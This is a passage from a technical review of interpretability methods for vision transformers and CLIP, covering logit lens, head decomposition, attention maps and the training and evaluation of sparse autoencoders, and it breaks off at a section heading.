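With CLIP, the user can choose the labels. CLIP normalises the final CLS vector and multiplies it by a projection matrix P to produce the image's embedding. The lens applies these steps to any token and compares the result with the embedding t of a caption:

e = P · LN(z)

score = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

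The score is the cosine similarity that CLIP uses, and the captions can include "a child" or "something yellow". The score only ranks the captions supplied, so one of them comes first even if none fits. CLIP's training compared only the final CLS vector with text, so readings from patches and early layers need the same caution as in a classifier.

Vision-language models have a vocabulary, so researchers can apply the original lens to their image tokens. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens decoded the tokens for a plate as "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on, while a hat and a bowl were readable in the earliest layers. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, so a missing word doesn't prove that the information is missing.

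### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens reads the running total at some point in the model. Direct logit attribution splits the final total into the amounts that each component added. Counted by head, ViT-B/32's final CLS vector is the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs, the starting vector and some biases. As in the "banana" calculation for layer-norm folding, a component that added the vector k contributes

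w · (γ ⊙ (k − mean(k))) / σ

to the score of a class with weight row w. Here γ is the scale in the final normalisation and σ is the standard deviation of the complete final vector. With σ held at its value for that image, the contributions and the bias terms add up exactly to the class score.

The difference between two classes' scores is usually more informative than a single score. A head that adds 2 to every class's score seems to support "tabby cat" but leaves the prediction unchanged. Subtracting one class's score from another's cancels that head's contribution. In Joseph's example, the contributions start to separate tabby cat and Border collie from banana at the eighth layer.

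The method counts only direct effects. Suppose a head in layer 3 adds information about ears, and a head in layer 9 uses it to raise the cat score. The method attributes the entire increase to the layer 9 head, although the layer 3 head was just as necessary.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and patch

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied the same idea to CLIP, whose output is also a sum. They split each head's part further by the token it came from. Leaving out normalisation, token i contributes

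c = P · (a · V · z)

where a is the attention from the CLS token to token i, V is the head's combined value and output matrix, and z is the token's vector. Summing over tokens gives a head's contribution, and summing over heads and layers gives a patch's contribution. All of these vectors lie in the space that CLIP shares with text, so researchers can compare them with captions.

Most of the direct contribution comes from late attention layers. When the researchers replaced every MLP's direct contribution with its average over ImageNet, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Accuracy also changed little when they did the same to all attention layers except the last four. The early layers still matter because later layers use their output. The MLP result may be specific to CLIP, since Vilas and colleagues found strong class-specific updates from late MLPs in most of their supervised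 classifiers.

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan to label the 64 heads in those last four layers. It starts with a head's contributions on many images and a pool of 3,498 captions generated with ChatGPT. It picks the caption whose direction accounts for the most variance in the contributions, removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining captions, and repeats. Accuracy was still 72.77% after they reduced each head to 60 caption directions and replaced all other components with their averages.

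Many heads had a theme. One head's top captions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and other heads had captions about colour, texture or location. The captions for a "counting" head included "Image with six subjects" but also "An image of the number 3", so it may respond to written numerals as well as quantities. Some heads had no clear theme.

The researchers tested the labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that places water and land birds on both water and land backgrounds. CLIP often relies on the background, and ViT-L/14 was 47.7% accurate on the worst-affected group. Averaging out the location heads raised this to 72.9%. The best of five random sets of ten heads gave 57.7%, so roughly 15 points of the gain depended on choosing the right heads. In ViT-H/14, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

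The patch contributions give a heatmap for any caption. On a segmentation test of 4,276 images, these heatmaps correctly assigned 75.21% of pixels to object or background, compared with 65.67% for raw attention. Raw attention gives only the weight a, while the patch contribution also depends on the vector the head moves and on whether that vector points towards the caption.

### Later work on heads

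*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) applies the approach to other ViTs, where restricting attention to windows or grids makes the sum harder to write down. A model has far fewer heads than concepts, so one head often mixes several concepts. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits the output of convolutional CLIP models into smaller contributions, each from one neuron and one head.

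Heads with a clear theme sometimes matter more to performance. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had ChatGPT name the theme of each head's top five TextSpan captions, and three language models judged whether each caption fitted the theme. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 78.10% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Its score fell to 63.93% without the heads whose captions all fitted, but only to 76.44% without the heads that had at most one fitting caption. A ViT-B/16 trained on the LAION dataset showed the reverse, scoring 78.91% without the well-matched heads and 75.38% without the poorly matched ones. The researchers also found that heads with consistent themes amplify social biases.

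Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, studied the language models inside vision-language systems. They showed that the logit lens amounts to one step of matching pursuit, an algorithm that rebuilds a signal from a few dictionary entries. Their method takes many steps and uses many examples at once. In the language model Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of eight or more heads linked to country names hurt answers that named countries more than other answers. Reversing heads chosen with the plain logit lens hurt both kinds equally. The method also found heads that control image classification and captioning.

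*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives reason to doubt that heads specialise much. It measured whether a few of a ViT's 12 heads per layer dominate the contributions for an image, and found that contributions were spread across heads barely more unevenly than across random groups of dimensions. This is compatible with the caption results, because a head that carries mainly colour can still contribute to almost every image, since almost every image has colours. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a few specialised heads produce each prediction.

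### Attention maps

In most language models, tokens can't attend to later ones, so almost half of each head's attention table is empty. A ViT uses the whole table (50 × 50 entries in ViT-B/32), and you can't tell which way information flows from the order of the tokens.

In the first layer, Joseph found geometric patterns and named a corner head, an edges head and a modulus head. The name "modulus" fits a pattern that repeats every seven positions, which on the 7 × 7 grid means patches in the same column. If a head's maps hardly change across unrelated images, the head probably depends more on position than on content.

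Joseph also found that attention scores are sometimes easier to interpret before softmax converts them into weights. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a score 3 higher than another gets about 20 times the weight, and weaker patterns disappear from the plot.

A clear attention map, like DINO's object outlines, is only a hypothesis about what the model uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends testing such hypotheses by ablating heads. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, show how much maps and ablation results can differ. They found a ViT-B/16 head that put 34.6% of its attention on one patch of corner text in a chest X-ray, 68 times what the patch would get if attention were spread evenly. The head favoured the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. Painting over the corner with realistic tissue raised the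 head's attention to the lungs by about half in those 123 images and barely changed it in the others, so the text does affect the map.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then ablated the same head in a classifier fine-tuned for diagnosis. The prediction changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. When they ablated three suspicious heads together, these figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other components carry the same signal, but the results fit equally well with a classifier that ignores the corner text. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. Ablating heads one at a time can also mislead when heads depend on or duplicate one another, a problem that *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) studies in video transformers.

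Work on typographic attacks has used attention maps to get better causal evidence. In one such attack, the word "Goose" written across a photograph of a cat makes CLIP classify it as a goose. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by how much of the CLS token's attention to patches falls on written text, then ablated them in that order, keeping only the ablations that helped. Accuracy rose by up to 22.06% on attacked ImageNet images and fell by less than 1% on the ordinary images.

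In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) objected that attention weights don't reveal what the attended tokens encode. They trained a sparse dictionary for each head and looked at the images that activated each entry. The images that activated an object entry were similar, while those that activated a text entry had little in common except lettering. Shifting attention away from the patches in the text heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%.

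### Decoding activations into images

Some image generators take a CLIP embedding as input, so they can generate a picture from an intermediate activation. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the Diffusion Lens, which other researchers had developed for text encoders, to the 48-layer CLIP encoder of the generator Kandinsky 2.2. The method normalises the residual stream at a chosen layer and passes it to the generator. The pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30, but most pictures from single attention heads had little to do with the input.

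Their Diffusion Steering Lens isolates one head's direct contribution. The researchers run the encoder on the real image and on random noise, and record the head's output in each run, x and x*. In the noise run, they replace the head's output with

x* + α(x − x*), with α = 100

and hold every later head and MLP at its noise-run output, so that none of them can react to the change. The generator then draws the result. With α this large, the difference between the two runs dominates the final vector, and the last normalisation brings the vector back to its usual length. The generator therefore receives mostly the direction that the head added, which probably explains why pictures were noisy at low α and stable above 10.

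To test the pictures, Takatsuki and colleagues placed a flower over ImageNet photographs and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose pictures showed a flower. Ablating these heads moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph. The effect was larger than for random heads and nearly as large as for heads found by a search that measured each head's effect directly. This is good evidence that the pictures identify relevant heads, although the study used only eight photographs.

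The details in a picture are less trustworthy. The generator is trained to produce realistic images, so it may add whiskers to a cat even when the head's output contains no information about whiskers. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can introduce artefacts and that the steering may alter the content. The method also needs a generator trained on the encoder's embeddings, and many encoders don't have one.

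## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image model

The logit lens and TextSpan can only describe an activation with labels that someone supplies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from the activations, and the researcher names the directions afterwards. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from the non-zero ones. These non-zero entries are the active latents, and L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

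### Three ways to make the code sparse

For an activation x, the encoder first computes one number per latent, the pre-activation π. An activation function turns π into the code f, and the decoder computes the reconstruction x̂:

π = W_enc (x − b) + b_enc

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The main designs differ in the activation function and the loss, and papers also differ slightly in where they put the biases.

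| Design | Code | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | f = π where π is positive, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ |
| Top-K | f = π for the k largest entries, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| JumpReLU | f = π where π exceeds a learned threshold θ, otherwise 0 | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀ |

‖f‖₁ is the sum of the code's entries, ‖f‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The L1 penalty in the ReLU design also shrinks the latents that stay active. If a latent should have the value a and its direction has length 1, the loss for an actual value f is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2 rather than at a. Halving the latents and doubling the length of the decoder's directions would also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the software usually fixes each direction's length at 1.

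Top-K autoencoders need no sparsity penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that, on language models, they reconstruct activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0. The user also sets L0 directly, which makes runs easier to compare. The drawback for images is that a patch of blank sky gets as many latents as a patch of a crowded street. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so it fixes only the average number of latents per patch.

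JumpReLU uses a threshold to determine whether a latent is active, without changing the value of latents above it. Suppose a "fur" latent has a pre-activation of 2 on fur and 0.3 on everything else. ReLU keeps both values. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false activation but also reduces the activation on fur to 1.7, whereas JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 outputs 2 on fur and 0 elsewhere.

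The threshold is awkward to train, because for any one token a tiny change in θ almost never changes the loss. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, showed that the average loss over many tokens does have a useful derivative. For latent i with direction d_i, it is

(E[2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂) | π_i = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i)

where p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. The expectation measures how much reconstruction suffers when latents right at the threshold switch off, and λ is the penalty saved. Training therefore raises the threshold when the saving exceeds the damage. The software estimates all this from tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed as well as Top-K or slightly better.

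### Prisma's settings

Prisma's developers describe their CLIP ViT-B/32 recipe most fully in a companion paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). They trained ReLU and Top-K autoencoders for every layer. Researchers who can train an autoencoder on only one layer have little evidence to help them choose which. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* found layer 20 of ViT-L/14 the easiest to interpret on an automated test, ahead of layer 22, which earlier work favoured, but the analysis was preliminary.

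Within a layer, sparse autoencoders are usually trained on the residual stream or the MLP output. Because the residual stream is a running sum, dictionaries for neighbouring layers overlap a good deal, which is less of a problem with MLP outputs. In Joseph and colleagues' tabulated results, the ReLU autoencoders were trained on MLP outputs and the Top-K ones on the residual stream, so differences between them may come from the site as much as the autoencoder design.

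The next choice, which has no equivalent in language models, is which tokens to train on. If the training data includes all 50 tokens, the CLS token contributes only 2% of the examples, although it alone determines CLIP's output. Training on the CLS token alone fixes that but gives no way to locate a feature in the image. Register tokens, which some models have, complicate the choice further. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 latents for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Just one latent was active only on the CLS token, but hundreds were active only on the four registers. Many of these responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or lens distortion. A researcher who discards the registers before training would probably miss them.

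A Prisma set covering all 12 layers, with 49,152 latents per dictionary, has about 906 million weights, more than ten times as many as the image encoder it was trained on. The Top-K versions keep 64, 128 or 256 latents active. For the ReLU versions, the team tried values of the sparsity penalty λ from 10⁻¹² to 1.

Joseph and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and used batches of 4,096 tokens, with a learning rate that rose for 200 steps and then decayed. They trained the general-purpose dictionaries for one epoch of ImageNet, or about 64 million tokens if every patch counts. That is rather few, since each autoencoder in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* had about 19 times as many, and 50 epochs at DINOv2's 261 tokens per image come to about 18 billion. Joseph and colleagues also trained dictionaries for two epochs on CelebA (photographs of celebrities)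 and Waterbirds, so that more of the latents would suit those tasks.

### Dead latents

A latent that is zero on every token gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay at zero for the rest of training. Such latents are called dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and found up to 90% dead when they took no precautions. Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose helped, and so did an auxiliary loss, which cut the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) writes the auxiliary loss out for a Top-K autoencoder as

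L_aux = average of ‖e − ê‖², with e = x − x̂ and ê = W_dec f_dead + b

where f_dead contains the largest pre-activations among the dead latents. In other words, the dead latents get the job of predicting whatever the live ones missed.

Prisma uses ghost gradients, an older remedy with the same aim that is easy to implement incorrectly. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released a widely used set of dictionaries, but Bloom then found that the code applied a ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations before the exponential that ghost gradients need. ReLU zeroes negative pre-activations and blocks their gradients, so the dead latents' encoder weights never changed. Few latents were dead anyway, at least in the later layers, which Bloom attributed to also having halved the dictionary's size. A low share of dead latents is therefore poor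 evidence that ghost gradients are working.

The share of live latents also varies with depth. In Bloom's set, 80% were alive at the first layer and 100% from the seventh onwards. Part of this trend comes from the training setup. Bloom used the same λ at every layer, but activations in GPT-2 grow with depth. If activations double in size, the squared error quadruples while the L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half as much weight relative to the error.

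A better reason to expect many dead latents in a ViT's early layers is that the CLS token starts out identical for every image, which leaves a CLS-only dictionary very little variation to encode there. Patches differ between images from the start, so a patch dictionary should not have the same problem. Joseph and colleagues report figures consistent with this for dictionaries trained on all tokens with λ = 10⁻⁴. The CLS token had about 3 active latents at layer 0, 16 at layer 4 and 31 at layer 5, while the average over all tokens was already 57 at layer 0 and 250 at layer 1. These are counts of active latents, so they are only indirect evidence of how many are dead.

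Much of a CLS dictionary can go unused, even at the last layer. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) ran Prisma's layer 11 CLS dictionary on 1.2 million ImageNet images and found that only 45.1% of its latents were active on two or more images. One reason may be the amount of training data. An epoch of ImageNet provides 1.28 million CLS vectors, or 26 per latent. At 4,096 vectors per batch, an epoch lasts about 313 steps, too few to trigger Bloom's ghost gradients, which start only after a latent has been inactive for 5,000 steps.

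### Are vision codes less sparse than language codes?

The Prisma paper reports that its CLIP dictionaries need 500 or more active latents per token, and one entry in its released results reaches 2,069. Bloom's GPT-2 Small dictionaries need 12 to 71. CLIP and GPT-2 Small both use 768-dimensional vectors, so vector size can't explain the gap.

CLIP can't need 2,069 features to describe a patch, because any vector built from 2,069 directions with positive weights can also be built exactly from at most 768 of them (Carathéodory's theorem). Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 Small, their measures of quality already got worse at 512 active latents, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens. With 500 or more active latents, "sparse" therefore loses much of its meaning.

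Very small penalties produced the largest L0 values. At layer 3, Joseph and colleagues got 1,978 active latents with λ = 10⁻⁵ and 417 with λ = 10⁻⁴. The larger penalty also reduced explained variance, the share of variation that the reconstruction reproduces, from 98.2% to 77.7%. Because the researcher's choice of penalty affects both L0 and explained variance, a fair comparison has to include both.

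| Model and site | Design | Active latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, input to block 0 | ReLU | 12 | 99.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, input to block 10 | ReLU | 54 | 91.1% |
| CLIP, MLP output, layer 0 | ReLU | 85 | 91.0% |
| CLIP, MLP output, layer 2 | ReLU | 691 | 90.3% |
| CLIP, residual stream, layer 2 | Top-K | 64 | 68% |
| CLIP, residual stream, layer 9 | Top-K | 64 | 83% |
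| DINOv2, output tokens | BatchTopK | 8 | over 88% |

At about 90% explained variance, CLIP's layer 2 needs nearly 13 times as many latents as GPT-2's block 10, but this compares CLIP's MLP outputs with GPT-2's residual stream. On CLIP's residual stream, 64 latents explain 68% to 83% of the variance over all tokens, while similar numbers explain 91% or more in GPT-2. The gap for patches therefore seems real but far smaller than the raw counts imply. There may be almost no gap for the CLS token, since Top-K codes with 64 active latents explain 84% to 96% of its variance in the Prisma paper.

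The DINOv2 result is the clearest exception to the claim that image models need hundreds of latents per token. Fel and colleagues needed an average of eight, although their dictionary had far more training than Prisma's. Explained variance can also make a code look better than it is when a few unusual tokens account for much of the variation, and differences between register, CLS and patch tokens probably take few latents to encode.

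One possible reason CLIP's patches need more latents than GPT-2's tokens is that a 32-pixel patch may contain an edge, two colours, a texture and part of an object, while a text token is often a single word. In support of this, Joseph and colleagues found more active latents on central patches, where photographers tend to put the subject, and *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* found outer patches easier to reconstruct with a fixed 32 latents. Both comparisons are between patches, so they show that content matters, but not that it explains the gap with text.

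The Prisma paper also normalises by the number of tokens, taking 50 for an image and 1,024 for a GPT-2 text. At 500 active latents per token, an image has 25,000 activations in total. A text of 1,024 tokens has between 12,500 and 73,000, so the gap disappears. But Neuronpedia, a site for browsing dictionaries, lists a context of 128 tokens for Bloom's autoencoders. A text of that length has only 1,600 to 9,100 activations, so the image has 3 to 16 times as many. Because the result depends on the chosen text length, the normalisation doesn't establish whether images activate more latents than text. Counting the distinct latents in each input would be more informative, since a latent for "grass" may be active on thirty patches.

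The remaining possibilities are that Prisma's dictionaries had too little training or too weak a penalty, and that image activations are only partly sparse. There is some evidence for partial sparsity in DINOv2, where Fel and colleagues found three latents that were active across the whole dataset and encoded whether a token lay at the left, right or bottom of the image. But these three can't account for hundreds of dense latents.

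Training the same Top-K autoencoder on the residual streams of CLIP, DINOv2 and GPT-2, then plotting explained variance against k, could separate most of these explanations. The runs would use the same dictionary size and number of tokens, with inputs scaled to the same size. Repeating the experiment with 16-pixel patches would test the explanation about content, since each patch covers a quarter of the area of a 32-pixel patch and should need fewer latents. Plotting each model's loss against k, with the autoencoder's reconstructions substituted for the original activations, would show whether the extra latents matter to the output.

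### Dictionaries anchored to the data

An autoencoder that reconstructs well can still learn a different dictionary on each training run. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained Top-K autoencoders on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. When they matched the directions of two dictionaries as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was 0.54. This could mean that roughly half the concepts survive a rerun, as they concluded, but it could equally mean that every concept shifts somewhat. A researcher who names a latent from one run therefore can't assume that a second run would contain it.

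Their remedy builds each direction out of real activations. They cluster the training activations into 32,000 centroids, the rows of a matrix C, and define the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W is non-negative and sums to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of centroids. Λ lets each direction deviate slightly from its average, by at most δ. The design is called an archetypal SAE without Λ and a relaxed archetypal SAE with it. Either version can replace the decoder of any of the three standard designs.

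On DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions, the relaxed version raised stability to 0.93, and explained variance hardly changed (89.3%, against 89.5% for plain Top-K). Older factorisation methods were just as stable but explained only 55% to 67% of the variance. Some of the stability may come from initialisation, because W starts as an identity matrix in the published pseudocode, so runs that share their centroids also start from the same dictionary.

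Other tests don't depend on agreement between runs. For a supervised ViT, Fel and colleagues looked for the dictionary direction closest to each class's row in the output head. With 32,000 directions, the average similarity was 0.50 for the relaxed version and 0.29 for Top-K. They also made collages of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20 and checked whether any latent indicated each object's presence. Accuracy on DINOv2 rose from 81% to 94%. The initial 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set.

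The drawback is a more crowded dictionary. Its two most similar directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for Top-K, so some latents are near-duplicates. A user who wants to switch off "rabbit ear" may find that a neighbouring latent has almost the same direction.

### What the DINOv2 dictionary contains

*Into the Rabbit Hull* applied this design to DINOv2 at a larger scale, with 128,000 centroids. To find which latents a task relies on, Fel and colleagues multiplied the weights of the task's trained linear readout by the dictionary, which gives each latent's effect on each output. They then weighted this effect by the latent's average activation.

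For outlining objects, all of the top 50 latents were active along contours. For estimating depth, most of the top latents responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. For classification, several classes, including rabbit and cat, had a latent among their top three that was active almost everywhere except on the animal. This background activity disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, which shows that the latent depends on the animal. A user who saw only a heatmap would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background, such as grass.

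Fel and colleagues also argue against treating DINOv2's features as independent, nearly perpendicular directions. The dictionary's directions were more alike than random ones, and some came in opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts. They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures, for example mostly "rabbit" among animals plus mostly "brown" among colours. This fits how attention works, since each head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds these averages together. However, the dictionary is weak evidence for the proposal, because building directions from averages of real activations makes them more alike anyway, as the 2,000-direction comparison showed on the same model.

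### Building sparsity into CLIP

An alternative is to make the model's own output sparse. Qin and colleagues widened CLIP's final projection by a factor of 72, to 55,296 dimensions for ViT-L/14, and put a ReLU after it. They then trained the model from scratch on 2.2 billion image-text pairs with CLIP's usual loss, without a decoder or sparsity penalty. In smaller trials, an L1 penalty or Top-K made the output sparse from the first steps and hurt accuracy, whereas with ReLU alone the sparsity developed gradually.

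About 365 of the finished model's dimensions (0.66%) were active. It averaged 75.6% on six classification benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% against 78.0%), and also worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several. The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the gains come from the sparsity or the extra parameters.

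They compared the latents with Prisma's using Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate the same latent, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP. On ImageNet, a sparser version of their model scored 0.559 and Prisma's CLS dictionary scored 0.519. The baseline for images from the whole dataset is 0.485. The sparser model also used 85.5% of its dimensions, while Prisma's dictionary used 45.1% of its latents. The two sets of latents come from different models with very different amounts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of built-in sparsity.

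Most of the new model's latents respond to text as well as images, so a researcher can name one by finding the words that activate it most. These names can change during training, as when one latent went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham" across checkpoints. The method makes only the final embedding sparse, so studying how earlier layers produce it still requires training a dictionary for each of those layers.

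## Testing a sparse autoencoder: reconstruction, meaning and steering

A good dictionary should preserve what the model does, contain latents that people can recognise, and let a researcher change the model's output by changing a latent. These properties need separate tests, because a dictionary can do well on one and badly on the others.

### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares the error of the reconstruction x̂ with the error of always predicting the average activation x̄:

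explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. Some papers instead report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Neither number measures whether the model uses the lost information. For example, a reconstruction could score well but lose a low-variance direction that separates two breeds of dog.

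Loss recovered measures the effect on the model. The researcher runs the same images through the model unchanged, then with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and then with the activation set to zero. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class. The three losses give

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

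The percentage is 100% when substituting the reconstruction does no harm and 0% when it does as much harm as deleting the activation, so it depends on how much damage the deletion does. Three of the CLIP dictionaries from Joseph and colleagues, all ReLU autoencoders trained on MLP outputs with λ = 10⁻⁴, show this dependence.

| Layer | Explained variance | Clean loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss with MLP zeroed | Loss recovered |
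|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.4% |
| 1 | 81.7% | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.4% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 3.415 | 3.497 | 4.581 | 92.9% |

The three dictionaries have similar loss-recovered scores, but the layer 1 dictionary raises the loss by 1.11 and the layer 3 dictionary by only 0.08. Zeroing the MLP in layer 1 raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase. The percentage alone doesn't show this, so the raw losses are worth reporting too.

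### When the reconstruction lowers the loss

The Prisma paper reports that substituting the reconstruction for the original activations sometimes lowers the model's loss. At the MLP output of CLIP's layer 11, the loss recovered is 135.77%, but the loss falls by only about 0.003. If that drop equals the extra 36%, zeroing the MLP must have raised the loss by only about 0.008, so the percentage is large because it divides one tiny number by another.

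CLIP's clean loss of 6.762 is oddly high for a model that classifies most ImageNet images correctly. It means a typical probability of 0.116% for the right class, barely above the 0.1% from a uniform guess across the 1,000 classes. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 6.908, which is ln 1000, the loss for that uniform guess.

The likely explanation is a missing multiplication. CLIP's cosine similarities all lie close together, so the model multiplies them by a learned scale, about 100 in the released models, before turning them into probabilities. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured an average similarity of 0.283 between an image and its own class name and 0.185 between an image and a random one. Without the scale, these averages give a loss of roughly

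ln 1000 + 0.185 − 0.283 = 6.81

which is close to the reported 6.762. Even a perfect classifier, with a similarity of 1 for the right class and −1 for all the others, would have an unscaled loss of 4.9. The zeroed result fits too. With the residual stream set to zero, the model returns the same scores for every image. At full scale those scores would favour some classes over others, and the average loss would be well above ln 1000. This is an inference from the numbers, and anyone who wants to rely on them should check the evaluation code.

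The steering paper from the same group adds to the doubt. It reports a clean loss of 3.41 for its ReLU dictionaries and 6.762 for its Top-K dictionaries, although both belong to CLIP ViT-B/32 and the clean loss doesn't depend on where the autoencoder attaches. The two sets of results must use different calculations, because the loss of 16.3 in layer 1 can't come from unscaled similarities, which never give a loss above 8.9. For the Top-K dictionaries, the loss recovered is exactly 100.0% at all 11 tabulated layers, although the reconstructions miss 17% to 32% of the variance. A missing scale would make the differences in loss small, but it is hard to see how it would eliminate them at every layer. The evaluation may never have passed the reconstruction on to the rest of the model.

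DINO, whose loss comes from an added readout, provides a more useful test. The Prisma paper reports a loss of 1.885 with the original activations and about 7.2 with the activations zeroed, and this gap of more than 5 leaves room for a bad reconstruction to show up. At some layers, the loss still falls slightly when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, so the missing scale can't be the whole explanation.

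An earlier result supports the same conclusion. *Towards Multimodal Interpretability* (Fry, 2024) reports that an autoencoder on the CLS token of CLIP ViT-L/14 gave a lower contrastive loss than the original model within 40,000 training tokens, while explaining only 86% of the variance. A commenter on the post suggested that the autoencoder removes noise. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet keeps mainly the directions that vary on ImageNet, and the information it discards may be useful on CLIP's much broader training data but act as noise on ImageNet. Fry suggested that the reconstruction error pushes apart classes that CLIP represents almost identically, such as the 118 kinds of dog. This explanation is less convincing, because a random error is as likely to move an image away from the right caption as towards it.

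The denoising explanation is plausible, but it needs adjusting for DINO, which was trained on images from ImageNet. In DINO's case, the autoencoder would have to discard information that training encouraged the model to encode but the readout doesn't need.

In CLIP, the loss can also fall without real improvement. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the image's vector, so if the reconstruction drops a component unrelated to any caption, the vector gets shorter and all its similarities rise in proportion. Shortening the vector by 2% would widen an average gap from 0.146 to 0.149, which would lower an unscaled loss by 0.003 without changing any image's predicted class.

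Three checks would help to separate these explanations:

- Accuracy shows whether the predictions improve or only the scores shift.
- A second dataset shows whether the discarded information was useful elsewhere.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, can produce a reconstruction with the same explained variance. If it lowers the loss equally, the benefit comes from discarding small variations and has little to do with sparse features.

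### What the top images show

To find out what a latent means, researchers usually start with the images that activate it most. In Fry's autoencoder, one latent's top images included the French football kit and a Dassault Rafale, a French fighter jet. Another latent seemed to stand for Italy, and its top images included a dog photograph with a watermark ending in ".it".

These sets of top images depend on the image collection. The set for Fry's Italy latent also included many ambulances, and the set for a Harry Potter latent included many bridges. Fry attributes this to ImageNet, which has classes for ambulances and bridges but none for countries or films. The Italy latent's top images can only show Italian things that ImageNet contains, and someone who sees only those images might label the latent "ambulance". Top images also leave out moderate activations, where a latent may respond to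 something else.

Fry checked a few latents by generating images that activate them strongly. The image for a tennis latent contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of the men's professional tour. This is better evidence than ImageNet photographs alone, because the generated image doesn't depend on which photographs the dataset includes. But the method was sensitive to its settings and took too much computation to run on thousands of latents.

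A dictionary can also contain many latents with no recognisable meaning. None of Fry's latents was dead over 524,288 images, but the vast majority belonged to a cluster of latents that were rarely active and responded to apparently random images. These latents had nearly the same encoder direction, so Fry treats them as a single feature. In a smaller dictionary, where an image activated about 26 latents on average, one image activated 6,458. Counting live latents can therefore greatly overstate how many features a dictionary has found.

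### Automatic labels

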